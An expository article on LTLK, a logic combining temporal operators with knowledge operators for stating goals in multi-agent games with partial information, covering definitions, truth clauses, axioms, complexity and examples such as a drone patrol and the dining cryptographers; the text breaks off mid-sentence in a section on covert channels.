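# LTLK: linear temporal logic with knowledge operators as a language for goals in games with partial information

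## What is a game with partial information, and how are goals in it written?

Linear temporal logic with knowledge, or LTLK, is a formal language for stating what a group of agents must achieve over time when each observes only part of the situation. It combines linear temporal logic, which describes how facts change along a sequence of moments, with epistemic logic, which describes what agents know. An agent can be anything that observes and acts, such as a robot, a computer on a network or a player in a game. Researchers in multi-agent systems write a goal in LTLK, then ask whether a team has strategies that guarantee it and whether a computer can find them.

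Maubert, Murano and colleagues (2020) give the example of drones that patrol an area divided into several zones, each safe or unsafe. The drones must choose their routes so that, at every moment and for every zone, at least one drone knows whether the zone is safe. Opposing agents try to keep the status of some zones secret. The goal is about what the drones know, and each drone has to choose its route based on what it has observed so far.

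### Arenas, plays and strategies

A small version of the patrol illustrates the definitions. Two drones and an intruder share three zones, A, B and C. Drone 1 moves first, then drone 2, then the intruder, and the cycle repeats. On its turn, a drone stays put or flies to another zone, while the intruder switches one zone between safe and unsafe or does nothing. Each drone senses only its own location, whether that zone is safe, and whose turn it is.

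The rules of such a game, without its goal, form an arena. In the definition that Maubert and colleagues use, an arena has seven components.

| Component | Meaning | In the small patrol |
|---|---|---|
| V | positions | every combination of drone locations, zone statuses and turn: 3 × 3 × 8 × 3 = 216 |
| V_I | initial positions | drone 1 over A, drone 2 over B, all zones safe, drone 1 to move |
| Act | actions | stay, fly to a zone, switch a zone, do nothing |
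| δ | moves: the position that follows when an agent takes an action | flying changes a drone's location, switching changes a zone's status |
| t | whose turn it is in each position | drone 1, drone 2 or the intruder |
| ≈_a | for each agent a, which positions look the same to a | for drone 1, positions with the same turn, the same location of drone 1 and the same status beneath it |
| λ | labels: the basic facts true in each position | safe_A, safe_B, safe_C |

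The observation relation ≈_a represents agent a's partial information. For drone 1, it divides the 216 positions into groups of twelve, because drone 1 cannot tell which of three places drone 2 is in or which of four combinations of statuses the two unseen zones have. The definition also requires that every agent can tell whose turn it is and that the agent to move can tell which actions are available to it.

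A play is an infinite sequence of positions that the moves allow, and a history is a finite initial part of a play. Plays are infinite because a patrol, like a network protocol, has no scheduled last move.

*Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information* (2018) notes that work in this field usually assumes perfect recall, meaning that an agent remembers everything it has observed. Under synchronous perfect recall, the agent also knows how many moves have passed. Two histories are then indistinguishable to agent a if they have the same length and their positions look the same to a at every step. Suppose drone 1 flew over B, found it unsafe, and now hovers over A. Its present view may be the same as if B had been safe, but it can tell the two histories apart because it remembers what it saw.

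A strategy for an agent assigns an action to every history at which the agent is to move. Some strategies depend on information the agent does not have. Suppose drone 1 stays over A while the intruder, out of its sight, either makes C unsafe or does nothing. Drone 1 observes the same thing in both histories, so it cannot follow the rule "fly to C if C has just become unsafe". The definition therefore allows only uniform strategies, which assign the same action to any two histories that the agent cannot tell apart.

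When each member of a team has a fixed uniform strategy, the outcomes are all the plays that start in an initial position and in which the team members follow their strategies. A winning condition is a set of plays, and the team wins the game if its members have uniform strategies whose outcomes all lie in that set.

Maubert and colleagues split all the agents into two teams, one that cooperates and one that opposes it. A modeller can account for component failures or bad weather by adding them to the opposing team. The outcomes include everything the opponents could do, even by a lucky guess, so the result doesn't depend on how much the opponents can see.

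A team can fall short of this standard even though its opponents have no way to force a defeat. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) describes a small example. The opponent moves to one of two positions that look the same to the player, who must then answer a or b. The right answer, which is a in one position and b in the other, leads to the target, and the wrong one leads to another round. A player who could see the position would win at once. But against any fixed uniform strategy, the opponent can choose the position where the player's next answer is wrong, every round. The opponent has no guarantee either, since the player may happen to guess right. With full information, one side always has a strategy that surely wins for goals of this kind. A player who tosses a coin each round does reach the target with probability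 1, but games with LTLK goals normally require fixed strategies and certain success.

Papers on synthesis, the automatic construction of programs, use different terms for the same objects. *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (van der Meyden and Vardi, 2013) uses "environment", "run" and "protocol" for what the games literature calls an arena, a play and a strategy. The two settings correspond closely. Computers on a network are the players, the programs they run are their strategies, and a correct set of programs is a winning set of strategies.

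### Goals about time

In most cases of interest, a winning condition is an infinite set of infinite sequences, so we cannot list its members and instead describe it with a formula. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 to verify computer programs, builds formulas from basic facts, the words "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and operators that refer to later moments.

Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate the operators with two robots that push a carriage from opposite sides. The carriage can stand in position 0, 1 or 2. Say that it goes round for ever in the order 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and so on, and evaluate each formula at the first moment:

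- X φ, "next", holds if φ is true one step later. X pos1 holds, because the carriage moves from 0 to 1.
- φ U ψ, "until", holds if ψ is true now or later and φ is true at every moment before that. (pos0 ∨ pos1) U pos2 holds.
- F φ, "finally", holds if φ is true now or at some later moment. F pos2 holds.
- G φ, "globally", holds if φ is true now and at every later moment. G pos0 fails, since the carriage leaves position 0 after one step.

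Only X and U are strictly necessary. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ: at no point does φ fail.

The operators can also be nested, and their order matters. GF pos2 holds on the carriage's path because at every moment a visit to position 2 still lies ahead, which means the carriage reaches position 2 infinitely often. FG pos2 fails on this path because it requires the carriage to stay at position 2 forever from some moment on. In the patrol, GF at_1A (where at_1A means "drone 1 is over A") requires drone 1 to return to A infinitely often, and G safe_A requires zone A to be safe at every moment. Each formula defines a winning condition, the set of plays on which it holds at the first moment.

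These operators alone cannot express the patrol goal. They refer to facts such as safe_C, but as van der Meyden and Vardi point out, temporal logic has no construct for an agent's uncertainty about those facts.

### What an agent knows at a single moment

Epistemic logic supplies the missing construct. Without time, its models consist of a fixed collection of situations and, for each agent a, a relation ≈_a that links the situations a cannot tell apart. The formula K_a φ, "agent a knows that φ", is true in a situation w if φ is true in every situation a cannot tell apart from w, that is, in every u with w ≈_a u.

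In the carriage example, robot 1 perceives only the colour of the floor, which is the same in positions 0 and 2. Robot 2 perceives only its texture, which is the same in positions 0 and 1. When the carriage is in position 0, robot 1 knows that it is not in position 1, so K_1 ¬pos1 and K_1 (pos0 ∨ pos2) are true, but K_1 pos0 is false. An agent can also know things about another agent's knowledge. For example, robot 1 knows that if the carriage were in position 2, robot 2 would know it.

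A player can also learn from not seeing something. *Synthesis of Surveillance Strategies via Belief Abstraction* (Bharadwaj, Dimitrova and Topcu, 2017) gives an example in which a robot tracks a moving target on a grid with obstacles. The robot knows that the target starts on square 18, from which the target can move to square 17, 19 or 23. Only 19 is in the robot's line of sight. If the target appears there, the robot knows where it is. If it doesn't, the robot can rule out 19, and its information set, the positions it still considers possible, is {17, 23}.

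For the patrol, the useful notion is knowing whether a zone is safe. Drone 1 knows whether C is safe if K_1 safe_C ∨ K_1 ¬safe_C is true. This differs from K_1 (safe_C ∨ ¬safe_C), which is true for any drone anywhere because C is always either safe or not. In the small patrol, the two drones always leave at least one zone uncovered. On its turn, the intruder can switch that zone or leave it alone, and neither drone will observe a difference. Neither drone then knows whether the zone is safe, so the team cannot win, however it flies. With a third drone that starts over C, the team wins by staying where it is.

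K_a describes what a single agent knows. When the carriage is in position 0, neither robot knows the carriage's position, but they could work it out by pooling what they perceive, because colour rules out position 1 and texture rules out position 2. Logicians call this distributed knowledge and write it with a separate operator. The patrol goal is stricter because it requires at least one drone to know on its own.

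In the arenas above, ≈_a is an equivalence relation. Every situation looks the same as itself; if w looks like u, then u looks like w; and if w looks like u and u looks like v, then w looks like v. Such a relation sorts all situations into separate groups, and K_a φ is true in a situation exactly when φ is true throughout its group. Three principles follow:

- K_a φ → φ. Whatever the agent knows is true, since the actual situation belongs to its own group.
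- K_a φ → K_a K_a φ. If the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. If φ holds throughout the group, then K_a φ is true at every member of the group.
- ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ. If the agent does not know something, it knows that it does not know it. One member of the group where φ fails makes K_a φ false at all of them.

Human knowledge may not obey these principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) calls the requirements of this interpretation very stringent, and describes the principle that knowers know that they know as a subject of continuing debate. The interpretation also makes agents ideal reasoners, because an agent that knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, automatically knows ψ. This is less of a problem for the design of systems, because K_a describes the information that has reached an agent, as an outside observer with a full view of the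 system would assess it, whether or not the agent has drawn the conclusion.

### Checking a system and synthesising a strategy

Model checking and synthesis are two computational problems that start from a formula. In model checking, the system has already been built, and the task is to decide whether the formula holds on all of its plays. In synthesis, an arena and a goal are given, and the task is to find strategies whose outcomes all meet the goal, or to establish that none exist. Van der Meyden and Vardi explain that synthesis is attractive because model checking comes late, after designers have already spent money on a design that probably contains errors.

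Early synthesis methods looked for any behaviour that makes the formula true and extracted a program from it. This works for a closed system, but in an open system the program has to satisfy the formula whatever its environment does, so finding one such behaviour is not enough. For example, G safe_A holds on some plays of the small patrol, such as those in which the intruder never touches zone A, but no strategy of the drones can guarantee it. In the late 1980s, several groups of researchers concluded that synthesis for open systems is a game against the environment, and that a correct program is a winning strategy in that game.

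Hidden information changes what a winning strategy looks like. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of LTL for finite sequences and gives an example with two on–off inputs, i and u, and one output, o. The controller decides when to stop. If u is on at the last step, o must have matched i at some step. If u is off at the last step, i or o must have been on at some step. A controller that sees both inputs before setting o needs only one step. A controller that sees only i must meet both conditions, because it cannot tell which one applies. If i is on, it turns o on and stops. If i is off, it leaves o off at the first step to match i, then turns o on at the second.

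Both problems are sorted into complexity classes, which describe how the time or memory needed for the hardest cases grows with the size of the input. A problem is in PSPACE if an algorithm can solve it using memory polynomial in the size of the input. Model checking for LTL is PSPACE-complete, which means it is in PSPACE and is as hard as any problem there. The known algorithms take time exponential in the length of the formula but only linear in the size of the system, which helps when a short formula describes a large system.

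A problem is in 2EXPTIME if an algorithm can solve it in time 2^(2^p(n)), where n is the size of the input and p is a polynomial. Even with p(n) = n, an input of size 10 gives a bound with 309 digits. Synthesis for LTL with full information is 2EXPTIME-complete. Alon and colleagues report the same class for the finite-sequence version, whether or not some inputs are hidden. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that such results depend on measuring the input by a compact formula. When the input is an explicit arena and the goal is to reach a target, the problem takes polynomial time with full information and exponential time with partial information.

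A problem is nonelementary if no fixed stack of exponentials can bound its running time, because the stack needed grows taller as the input grows. *Complexity Hierarchies Beyond Elementary* (2013) sorts many such problems from logic and verification into finer classes. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however long it runs. Synthesis for teams with partial information is undecidable in general, and much of the research on it is about finding restricted games for which an algorithm exists.

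## What does LTLK add, and when is a formula true on a play?

LTLK combines LTL, whose formulas are true or false at moments of a play, with epistemic logic, whose formulas are true or false in a fixed collection of situations. It treats each moment of each play as a situation. An agent knows something at a moment of a play if it is true at the same moment of every play that has so far looked the same to the agent as the current one.

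The grammar that Maubert and colleagues use lists every way of forming a formula:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ | K_a φ

The letter p stands for any basic fact, a for any agent, and each φ on the right for any formula the grammar produces. The operators ∧, →, F and G are abbreviations, as in LTL. Removing K_a from the grammar gives LTL, and removing X and U instead gives epistemic logic.

Because the rules can apply in any order, time and knowledge can each stand inside the other. In the small patrol, X K_1 safe_C means that at the next moment drone 1 will know that C is safe. K_1 X safe_C means that drone 1 knows now that C will be safe at the next moment. The patrol goal becomes a single formula:

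G ⋀_z ⋁_a (K_a safe_z ∨ K_a ¬safe_z)

The symbol ⋀_z means "for every zone z", and ⋁_a means "for at least one drone a".

### From positions to histories

Let π_i be the position of play π at moment i, counting from 0, and let π_≤i be the history π_0 π_1 … π_i. We write h ≈_a h′ when agent a cannot tell the histories h and h′ apart under synchronous perfect recall. This means that h and h′ have the same length and h_k ≈_a h′_k at every step k, so the agent knows how many steps have passed and remembers what it observed at each one.

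A history can tell an agent much more than its last position does. Suppose that drone 1 stays over A during the first round of the patrol, so that the intruder acts for the first time between moments 2 and 3. At moment 3, what drone 1 sees is compatible with twelve positions: three places for drone 2 times four combinations of statuses for B and C. Its memory of the first round narrows these down:

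- If A is still safe, the intruder did nothing, switched B or switched C. It cannot have switched both in one turn, so three combinations remain, which makes nine positions.
- If A has become unsafe, the intruder used its turn on A. B and C must still be safe, and only the place of drone 2 is open, which leaves three positions.

So when drone 1 sees A become unsafe, it knows that C is safe, although it has never been there.

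This inference relies on the drone knowing how the game began. Maubert and colleagues require only outcomes to start in an initial position, and K_a ranges over plays that start anywhere. Read literally, their definition means that drone 1 cannot rule out that C was unsafe from the start. Van der Meyden and Vardi require every run to begin in an initial state, and "play" has that narrower meaning from here on. The two definitions give the same result if every agent can tell initial positions from non-initial ones, which a modeller can arrange by visibly marking the initial positions.

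### The truth clauses

The notation π, i ⊨ φ means that φ is true at moment i of play π. The definition of ⊨ has one clause for each line of the grammar.

| Formula | True at moment i of π when |
|---|---|
| p | p is one of the labels in λ(π_i) |
| ¬φ | φ is not true at moment i of π |
| φ ∨ ψ | φ or ψ, or both, are true at moment i of π |
| X φ | π, i + 1 ⊨ φ |
| φ U ψ | there is a moment j ≥ i with π, j ⊨ ψ, and π, k ⊨ φ for every k with i ≤ k < j |
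| K_a φ | π′, i ⊨ φ for every play π′ with π′_≤i ≈_a π_≤i |

Only the last clause involves any play other than π. The formula K_a φ is true at moment i of π exactly when φ is true at moment i of every play whose first i + 1 positions look the same to a as those of π.

The comparison stops at moment i, so some of these plays share the exact history of π and then continue differently. For an agent that sees every position in full, K_a φ therefore means that φ is true however the play continues. Even this agent knows F p only if p is unavoidable.

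The clause also gives every agent complete knowledge of the arena. If φ is true at moment i on all plays, every agent knows φ at that moment and knows that the others know it. Drone 1 could therefore use the rule that the intruder switches at most one zone per turn.

Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, proves that K_a φ holds at a moment exactly when φ holds on every execution that fits a's observations up to then. K_a φ therefore has the same truth value after any two histories that a cannot tell apart, so a uniform strategy can use it as a condition. For example, drone 1 can follow the rule "fly to C unless you know that C is safe".

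The truth of an LTL formula on a play depends only on the play's labels, but that of an LTLK formula can also depend on what else could have happened. In a play of the patrol where the intruder does nothing and drone 1 stays over A, K_1 safe_C is false at moment 3 because the intruder could have switched C. If the rules let the intruder switch only A and B, K_1 safe_C would be true at that moment on the same sequence of positions. The clause ranges over all plays of the arena, including those that do not follow the agents' strategies.

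As in LTL, a formula φ defines a winning condition:

Win_φ = {π : π, 0 ⊨ φ}

A formula without temporal operators concerns only the start of the game, so goals usually contain F or G. For example, the winning condition of F K_1 ¬safe_C is the set of plays on which drone 1 knows at some moment that C is unsafe.

### One logic under several names

The logic has several names. Maubert and colleagues call it LTLK, as do Męski, Penczek and Szreter (2012), in work on model checking, and Aghamov, Baier and colleagues (2025), in *Model Checking Linear Temporal Logic with Standpoint Modalities*. The latter two papers also call it CKL, with a subscript for the number of agents. The C refers to an operator for common knowledge, though Aghamov and colleagues leave that operator out. Common knowledge of φ holds when everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end. Halpern,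 van der Meyden and Vardi (2004), in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, write KL_m for the language of m agents without common knowledge.

*Safraless Synthesis for Epistemic Temporal Specifications* (Bozianu, Dima and Filiot, 2014) and *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) use the name KLTL. *Reasoning About Knowledge on Regular Expressions is 2EXPTIME-complete* (2025) uses LTL_K, and Bollig writes LTL with a tilde. Like Bollig, Finkbeiner and Siber include operators for the past. They give each agent a set of basic facts it can see, instead of a relation on positions, and two positions look the same to the agent when those facts are the same at both. Aghamov and colleagues do this for their own logic too, show how to translate between the two styles, and call the difference mostly syntactic.

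Some differences between papers' definitions can change whether a formula is true. Halpern and colleagues trace logics of knowledge and time to a proposal by Sato in 1977 and note that later logics often share a notation but differ in substance. Halpern and Vardi had earlier distinguished 96 such logics, combining six languages with sixteen sets of assumptions about agents' memory, clocks, learning and starting states.

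### A switch and an unreliable light

Van der Meyden and Vardi illustrate the definitions with a toggle switch and a light that should show whether the switch is on. If the light is on, the switch is on, but the light is faulty and may be off while the switch is on. At each step the agent toggles the switch or does nothing. If the agent does nothing while the switch is on, an unreliable timer may turn it off. The agent sees only the light.

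There are three positions, which Bozianu and colleagues number as follows:

| Position | Switch | Light | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | on | on | light |
| s2 | on | off | dark |
| s3 | off | off | dark |

Play starts in s1 or s2, so the switch is on at the start. From either of these positions, toggling leads to s3, and doing nothing leads to s1 or s2 or, if the timer runs out, to s3. From s3, toggling leads to s1 or s2, and doing nothing leads back to s3. Any position can therefore follow any position, including itself, so the plays are all infinite sequences of s1, s2 and s3 that begin with s1 or s2. The positions do not record the agent's own actions, so K does not depend on them.

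The goal is for the agent always to know whether the switch is on, which is written G(K on ∨ K ¬on). K needs no subscript because there is only one agent. The table shows whether the formula inside G is true at each point along a play that begins s2, s1, s2, s3, s1.

| Moment | Position | Agent sees | Positions still possible | K on | K ¬on | K on ∨ K ¬on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s2 | dark | s2 | true | false | true |
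| 1 | s1 | light | s1 | true | false | true |
| 2 | s2 | dark | s2, s3 | false | false | false |
| 3 | s3 | dark | s2, s3 | false | false | false |
| 4 | s1 | light | s1 | true | false | true |

At moment 0 the agent knows that the switch is on even though the light is dark, because no play starts in s3. At moment 2 the position is s2 again and the light is dark again, but now the agent cannot rule out s3. Remembering moments 0 and 1 doesn't help, since any position can follow any other. From moment 1 on, the formula inside G is true exactly when the light is on. K ¬on is never true on any play, because a dark light always leaves s2 possible.

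The whole formula is therefore true on only two plays, s1 s1 s1 … and s2 s1 s1 …, on which the light is on from moment 1 onwards. The agent has no strategy that guarantees this, because the light may stay dark whatever the agent does. Van der Meyden and Vardi find a winning strategy in this example, but only because they restrict K to the plays that the agent's strategy allows. If play could also start in s3, a dark light at moment 0 would leave two positions possible, and the formula would be true only on s1 s1 s1 ….

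Bozianu and colleagues use the same switch to show how the set of plays affects knowledge of the future. Let "light" mean that the light is on. They first consider only the plays that eventually stay in s1 forever. G K F light is true on each of these plays because, whatever the agent has seen, the light will come on in every play it still considers possible. If all plays of the arena are included, K F light is false whenever the light is off, because it might never come on again.

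### Knowledge about other agents' knowledge

The truth clauses apply to nested formulas from the inside out. K_a K_b p is true at moment i of π if K_b p is true at moment i of every play that looks the same as π to player a up to that moment. It is false if there is a play π′ that a cannot tell apart from π up to moment i, and a play π″ that b cannot tell apart from π′ up to moment i, such that p is false at moment i of π″.

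Bollig gives an example with two plays. A hidden fact h is true at the start of one play and false on the other. A signal r then occurs on both, and a signal s follows only if h is true. Agent a sees only r, and agent b sees only s.

| Play | Moment 0 | Moment 1 | Moment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π | h | h, r | h, s |
| π′ | none | r | none |

At moment 2, b can tell the plays apart by whether s has occurred, but they look identical to a. On π at this moment, K_b h is true but K_a K_b h is false, because a cannot rule out π′, on which h is false. The formula K_a (K_b h ∨ K_b ¬h) is still true, since b knows the value of h on both plays. So a knows that b knows whether h is true, but a does not know whether h is true. Agent b knows that a does not know this, so K_b ¬K_a h is also true.

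K_a K_b h would have required a to know h too. Whatever b knows is true, so if a knows that b knows h, then a knows h. A goal that requires one agent to know that another has some information, without learning it, therefore needs the weaker formula with "whether".

### Knowing the future and knowing later

K_a F p means that the agent knows now that p will happen. F K_a p means that at some moment the agent will know that p is true. Neither formula implies the other.

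K_a F p can be true when F K_a p is false. Suppose a courier comes to the door at either moment 1 or moment 2, leaves at once and never returns. The agent has a clock but sees and hears nothing. At moment 0 it knows that the courier will come. At moment 1 it cannot rule out that the courier is still to come, and at moment 2 it cannot rule out that the courier has already left, so it never knows that the courier is at the door.

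Conversely, F K p can be true when K F p is false. An example is the play s2 s1 s1 … of the toggle switch, where p means "the light is on". At moment 1 the agent sees that the light is on, so F K p is true at moment 0. But K F p is false at moment 0, because the light never comes on in the play s2 s2 s2 …, which the agent can't yet distinguish from the actual play.

The courier example depends on p becoming false again. If the agent instead knows that p will happen and then stay true, K_a F p does imply F K_a p in a finite arena. If there were no limit on how long p could take, then for every N some play that looks like π up to the present would still lack p after N further steps. Since there are finitely many positions, König's lemma would then give a single such play on which p never happens, contradicting K_a F p. So there is some N after which p is true on all the plays that the agent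 considers possible, and by then it knows p.

With X in place of F, the implication in one direction always holds under synchronous perfect recall:

K_a X φ → X K_a φ

Suppose that K_a X φ is true at moment i of π. Take any play π′ that looks the same to a as π up to moment i + 1. The two plays also look the same to a up to moment i. Since a knows X φ at moment i of π, X φ is true at moment i of π′, so φ is true at moment i + 1 of π′. This holds for every such π′, so K_a φ is true at moment i + 1 of π, and X K_a φ is true at moment i of π.

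The converse fails because agents can learn. At moment 0 of the play s2 s1 s1 …, X K light is true because the agent will see the light at moment 1, but K X light is false because, as far as the agent knows, the next position might be dark.

Removing the last position works only because the agent has a memory and a clock. Halpern and colleagues point out that the implication is not valid for agents with perfect recall but no clock. For instance, suppose p is false at moment 0 and true at every later moment. Suppose also that the agent has no clock and its view never changes. It always knows X p, because p is true one step after any moment. But at moment 1 it does not know p, because it cannot rule out that it is still at moment 0.

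The implication for X also holds for G. If an agent knows that φ will always be true, then it will always know that φ is true, so K_a G φ → G K_a φ holds. The converse fails on s1 s1 s1 …, where the agent always sees that the light is on but never knows that it will stay on.

An agent with perfect recall keeps its knowledge about the past, but K_a φ may still become false, because φ itself may become false. Let P φ mean that φ is true now or was true at some earlier moment. Bollig proves that K_a φ → G K_a P φ, meaning that an agent that knows φ will always know that φ was true at some time. This again holds because two histories that look the same up to a later moment also look the same up to the present one. If drone 1 finds B unsafe and flies away, it will always know that B was once unsafe, though it may soon not know whether B still is.

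### A complete set of axioms

Halpern and colleagues asked which principles are enough to derive every law of knowledge and time. A formula is valid for a class of systems if it is true at every moment of every play in every system of that class. An axiom system is sound if it proves only valid formulas, and complete if it proves all of them. Their basic system combines axioms for knowledge with axioms for time:

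- all tautologies of propositional logic
- K_a φ ∧ K_a (φ → ψ) → K_a ψ, together with K_a φ → φ, K_a φ → K_a K_a φ and ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ
- X φ ∧ X (φ → ψ) → X ψ, and X ¬φ ↔ ¬X φ, which reflects that each moment has exactly one successor
- φ U ψ ↔ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X (φ U ψ)), which reduces "until" to the present and the next moment

The rules of inference allow the step from φ and φ → ψ to ψ, and from a proved formula φ to K_a φ and to X φ. Another rule, a form of induction over time, allows the step from χ → ¬ψ ∧ X χ to χ → ¬(φ U ψ). If χ rules out ψ now and carries over to the next moment, then ψ never happens once χ holds.

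No axiom in this list contains both K and X. These axioms are enough for systems in which agents may forget, and adding a clock yields no new valid formulas in this language. If agents have perfect recall or cannot learn, knowledge and time interact, and another axiom is needed.

| Assumption about the agents | Axiom to add |
|---|---|
| none, or only a clock | none |
| perfect recall and a clock | K_a X φ → X K_a φ |
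| perfect recall without a clock | K_a φ₁ ∧ X (K_a φ₂ ∧ ¬K_a φ₃) → ¬K_a ¬(K_a φ₁ U (K_a φ₂ U ¬φ₃)) |
| no learning and a clock | X K_a φ → K_a X φ |
| perfect recall, no learning and a clock | K_a X φ → X K_a φ and X K_a φ → K_a X φ |

An agent that does not learn can never distinguish two plays later if it cannot distinguish them now. The axiom for this property is the converse of the axiom for perfect recall with a clock.

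Under synchronous perfect recall, the only additional axiom is K_a X φ → X K_a φ. The law K_a G φ → G K_a φ, for example, follows from it. Since G φ implies X G φ, an agent that knows G φ also knows X G φ, and by the axiom it will know G φ at the next moment. The same argument applies at every later moment, so the agent always knows G φ and therefore φ.

Without a clock, the axiom for perfect recall is the longer one in the table. Ladner and Reif had discussed K_a G φ → G K_a φ as an axiom, and Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi conjectured in an early draft of their textbook that it was sufficient for perfect recall. Van der Meyden refuted this in 1994.

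These theorems concern systems that may contain any set of plays, whereas the plays of an arena are all the sequences that its moves allow. The axioms remain sound for arenas, but they are not complete for finite ones. By the argument from König's lemma, the formula

K_a (F p ∧ G (p → X p)) → F K_a p

is valid for finite arenas. It fails in a system where p becomes true at moment 1, 2, 3 and so on, with one play for each number, and the agent sees only the clock. At every moment the agent considers a play possible on which p is still to come, so it never knows p. Because the axioms are sound for this system too, they cannot prove the formula.

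The interaction between memory and time also makes valid formulas much harder to recognise. For agents that may forget, deciding validity in the language without common knowledge is in PSPACE. With perfect recall, the problem takes double-exponential time for a single agent and is nonelementary for two or more. The number of exponentials is one more than the number of alternations between different agents' K operators, under a convention that counts three alternations in K_1 ¬K_2 K_1 p and one in K_1 G K_1 p. If the language also includes common knowledge, two or more agents with perfect recall have no complete axiom system, because such a system would let a program list all the valid formulas, and no program can do so.

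## Why state a goal in terms of what agents know?

Designers of distributed systems often state rules about what a component knows. One example from van der Meyden and Vardi is that a computer should send an acknowledgement as soon as it knows that a message has arrived. LTL cannot express this rule, because it cannot mention the computer's uncertainty. In LTLK the rule is

G (K received → ack)

The nearest LTL formula, G (received → ack), requires the computer to acknowledge a message as soon as it arrives, even if the computer cannot yet tell that it has arrived. The computer could satisfy this formula by always acknowledging, so a designer would add G (ack → received), which forbids acknowledgements before the message arrives. If the computer notices arrivals only after an unpredictable delay, no uniform strategy guarantees both LTL formulas, but one can guarantee the LTLK rule together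 with G (ack → received).

The added formula contains no K, but it still requires the computer to know that the message has arrived before acknowledging it. Under a uniform strategy, if the computer acknowledges after one history, it also acknowledges after every history that looks the same to it. So to avoid ever acknowledging too early, it can acknowledge only when the message has arrived in all of those histories that the strategy allows.

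The LTLK rule also does not specify how the computer gets its knowledge. Suppose a relay station forwards a message and must then confirm delivery. If the channel always delivers within three steps, a relay with a clock can confirm after three steps without a further signal. If the channel can lose messages, the relay has to wait for a reply. The two relays need different programs, but the goal is the same. Van der Meyden and Vardi list this as an advantage of such goals, because it makes a program easier to modify when the network changes.

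Some rules concern knowledge of the future. *Synthesis of Distributed Systems from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (van der Meyden and Wilke, 2005) mentions a process that should undo its part of a transaction and stop once it knows that the transaction will be aborted. This condition, K_a F aborted, can become true well before the abort happens.

### Kinds of knowledge goal

| Kind of goal | Formula | Meaning |
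|---|---|---|
| acting on knowledge | G (K_a p → q) | whenever a knows p, q is true |
| learning a fact | F K_a p | at some moment a knows p |
| learning whether | F (K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p) | at some moment a knows whether p is true |
| staying informed | G (K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p) | a always knows whether p is true |
| secrecy | G ¬K_b p | b never knows p |
| two-sided secrecy | G (¬K_b p ∧ ¬K_b ¬p) | b never knows whether p is true |
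| confirmed delivery | F K_a K_b p | at some moment a knows that b knows p |

A team can guarantee F K_a p, meaning that agent a eventually knows p, only if it can guarantee that p becomes true, because agents can only know what is true. When the team doesn't control p, the sensible goal is for the agent to learn whether p is true.

The goal of staying informed, which the drone patrol has for each zone, applies from moment 0, so an agent that starts out ignorant has lost before it can act. This can happen in the toggle switch example if play may also start with the switch off. The weaker goal FG (K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p) gives the agent time to find out whether p is true.

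One-sided secrecy, written G ¬K_b p, allows b to know that p is false. If p means "the vault is open", the formula only requires that b is unsure whenever the vault is open. When the vault is closed, b may know that it is closed.

Perfect recall is a cautious assumption for secrecy goals. If an opponent that remembers every observation cannot work out p, neither can one that makes the same observations but forgets some. For this reason, Van der Meyden and Wilke recommend assuming perfect recall to find out what the most powerful adversary could learn.

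### Learning and secrecy together: the dining cryptographers

A team can often guarantee secrecy by doing nothing, so practical goals usually combine secrecy with learning. The standard example is David Chaum's dining cryptographers protocol. *Abstraction for Epistemic Model Checking of Dining Cryptographers-based Protocols* (Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden, 2010) retells and analyses it. Three cryptographers learn that either one of them or the US National Security Agency (NSA) has already paid for their dinner. They want to find out whether the NSA paid, but if one of them did, the other two must not learn who it was.

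Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they can see show the same side or different sides, but a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite. Each coin affects two announcements, so the coins cancel out. The number of "different" announcements is odd if a cryptographer paid and even if the NSA did.

To see why the payer stays hidden, number the cryptographers 0, 1 and 2, and suppose that 0 did not pay and sees two heads. The following two plays look the same to 0:

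| Payer | Coin between 1 and 2 | 0 announces | 1 announces | 2 announces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | same | different | same |
| 2 | tails | same | different | same |

There is one "different", so 0 knows that 1 or 2 paid. 0 cannot tell which of them paid, because that depends on whether the coin that 0 cannot see is heads or tails.

*Optimizing Epistemic Model Checking using Conditional Independence* (2016) describes the goal for cryptographer 0 at the end of the protocol. Cryptographer 0 must know that nobody at the table paid, or know that it paid itself, or know that one of the others paid without knowing which:

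K_0 (¬paid_0 ∧ ¬paid_1 ∧ ¬paid_2) ∨ K_0 paid_0 ∨ (K_0 (paid_1 ∨ paid_2) ∧ ¬K_0 paid_1 ∧ ¬K_0 paid_2)

The last case requires knowledge and ignorance at the same time. If everyone stayed silent, K_0 (paid_1 ∨ paid_2) would fail, and if the payer admitted paying, ¬K_0 paid_1 or ¬K_0 paid_2 would fail. More generally, van der Meyden and Wilke describe anonymous broadcast as a goal in which everyone learns a message but only the sender knows who sent it.

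Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden compare the protocol with a trusted third party who privately asks each cryptographer "did you pay?" and announces only whether the number of payers is odd. They prove that every formula about the payments built with K operators, however deeply nested, has the same truth value in both cases. So besides hiding the payer, the protocol reveals nothing extra about what the cryptographers know of each other's knowledge. The result also makes it possible to check the simpler third-party version instead, which is faster by several orders of magnitude.

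### High and Low: looking for a leak

A knowledge goal can also describe an attack. Van der Meyden and Wilke consider a system with two agents, High and Low. High sees everything Low sees and also has some private information. The security policy allows information to flow from Low to High but not from High to Low. But the system may contain a covert channel, a way of passing information that its designers did not intend. Low may also have planted a Trojan horse, a program that runs at High and secretly works for Low.

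Let p be a fact that depends only on High's private information and that neither agent can change. The question is whether High and Low have strategies that guarantee

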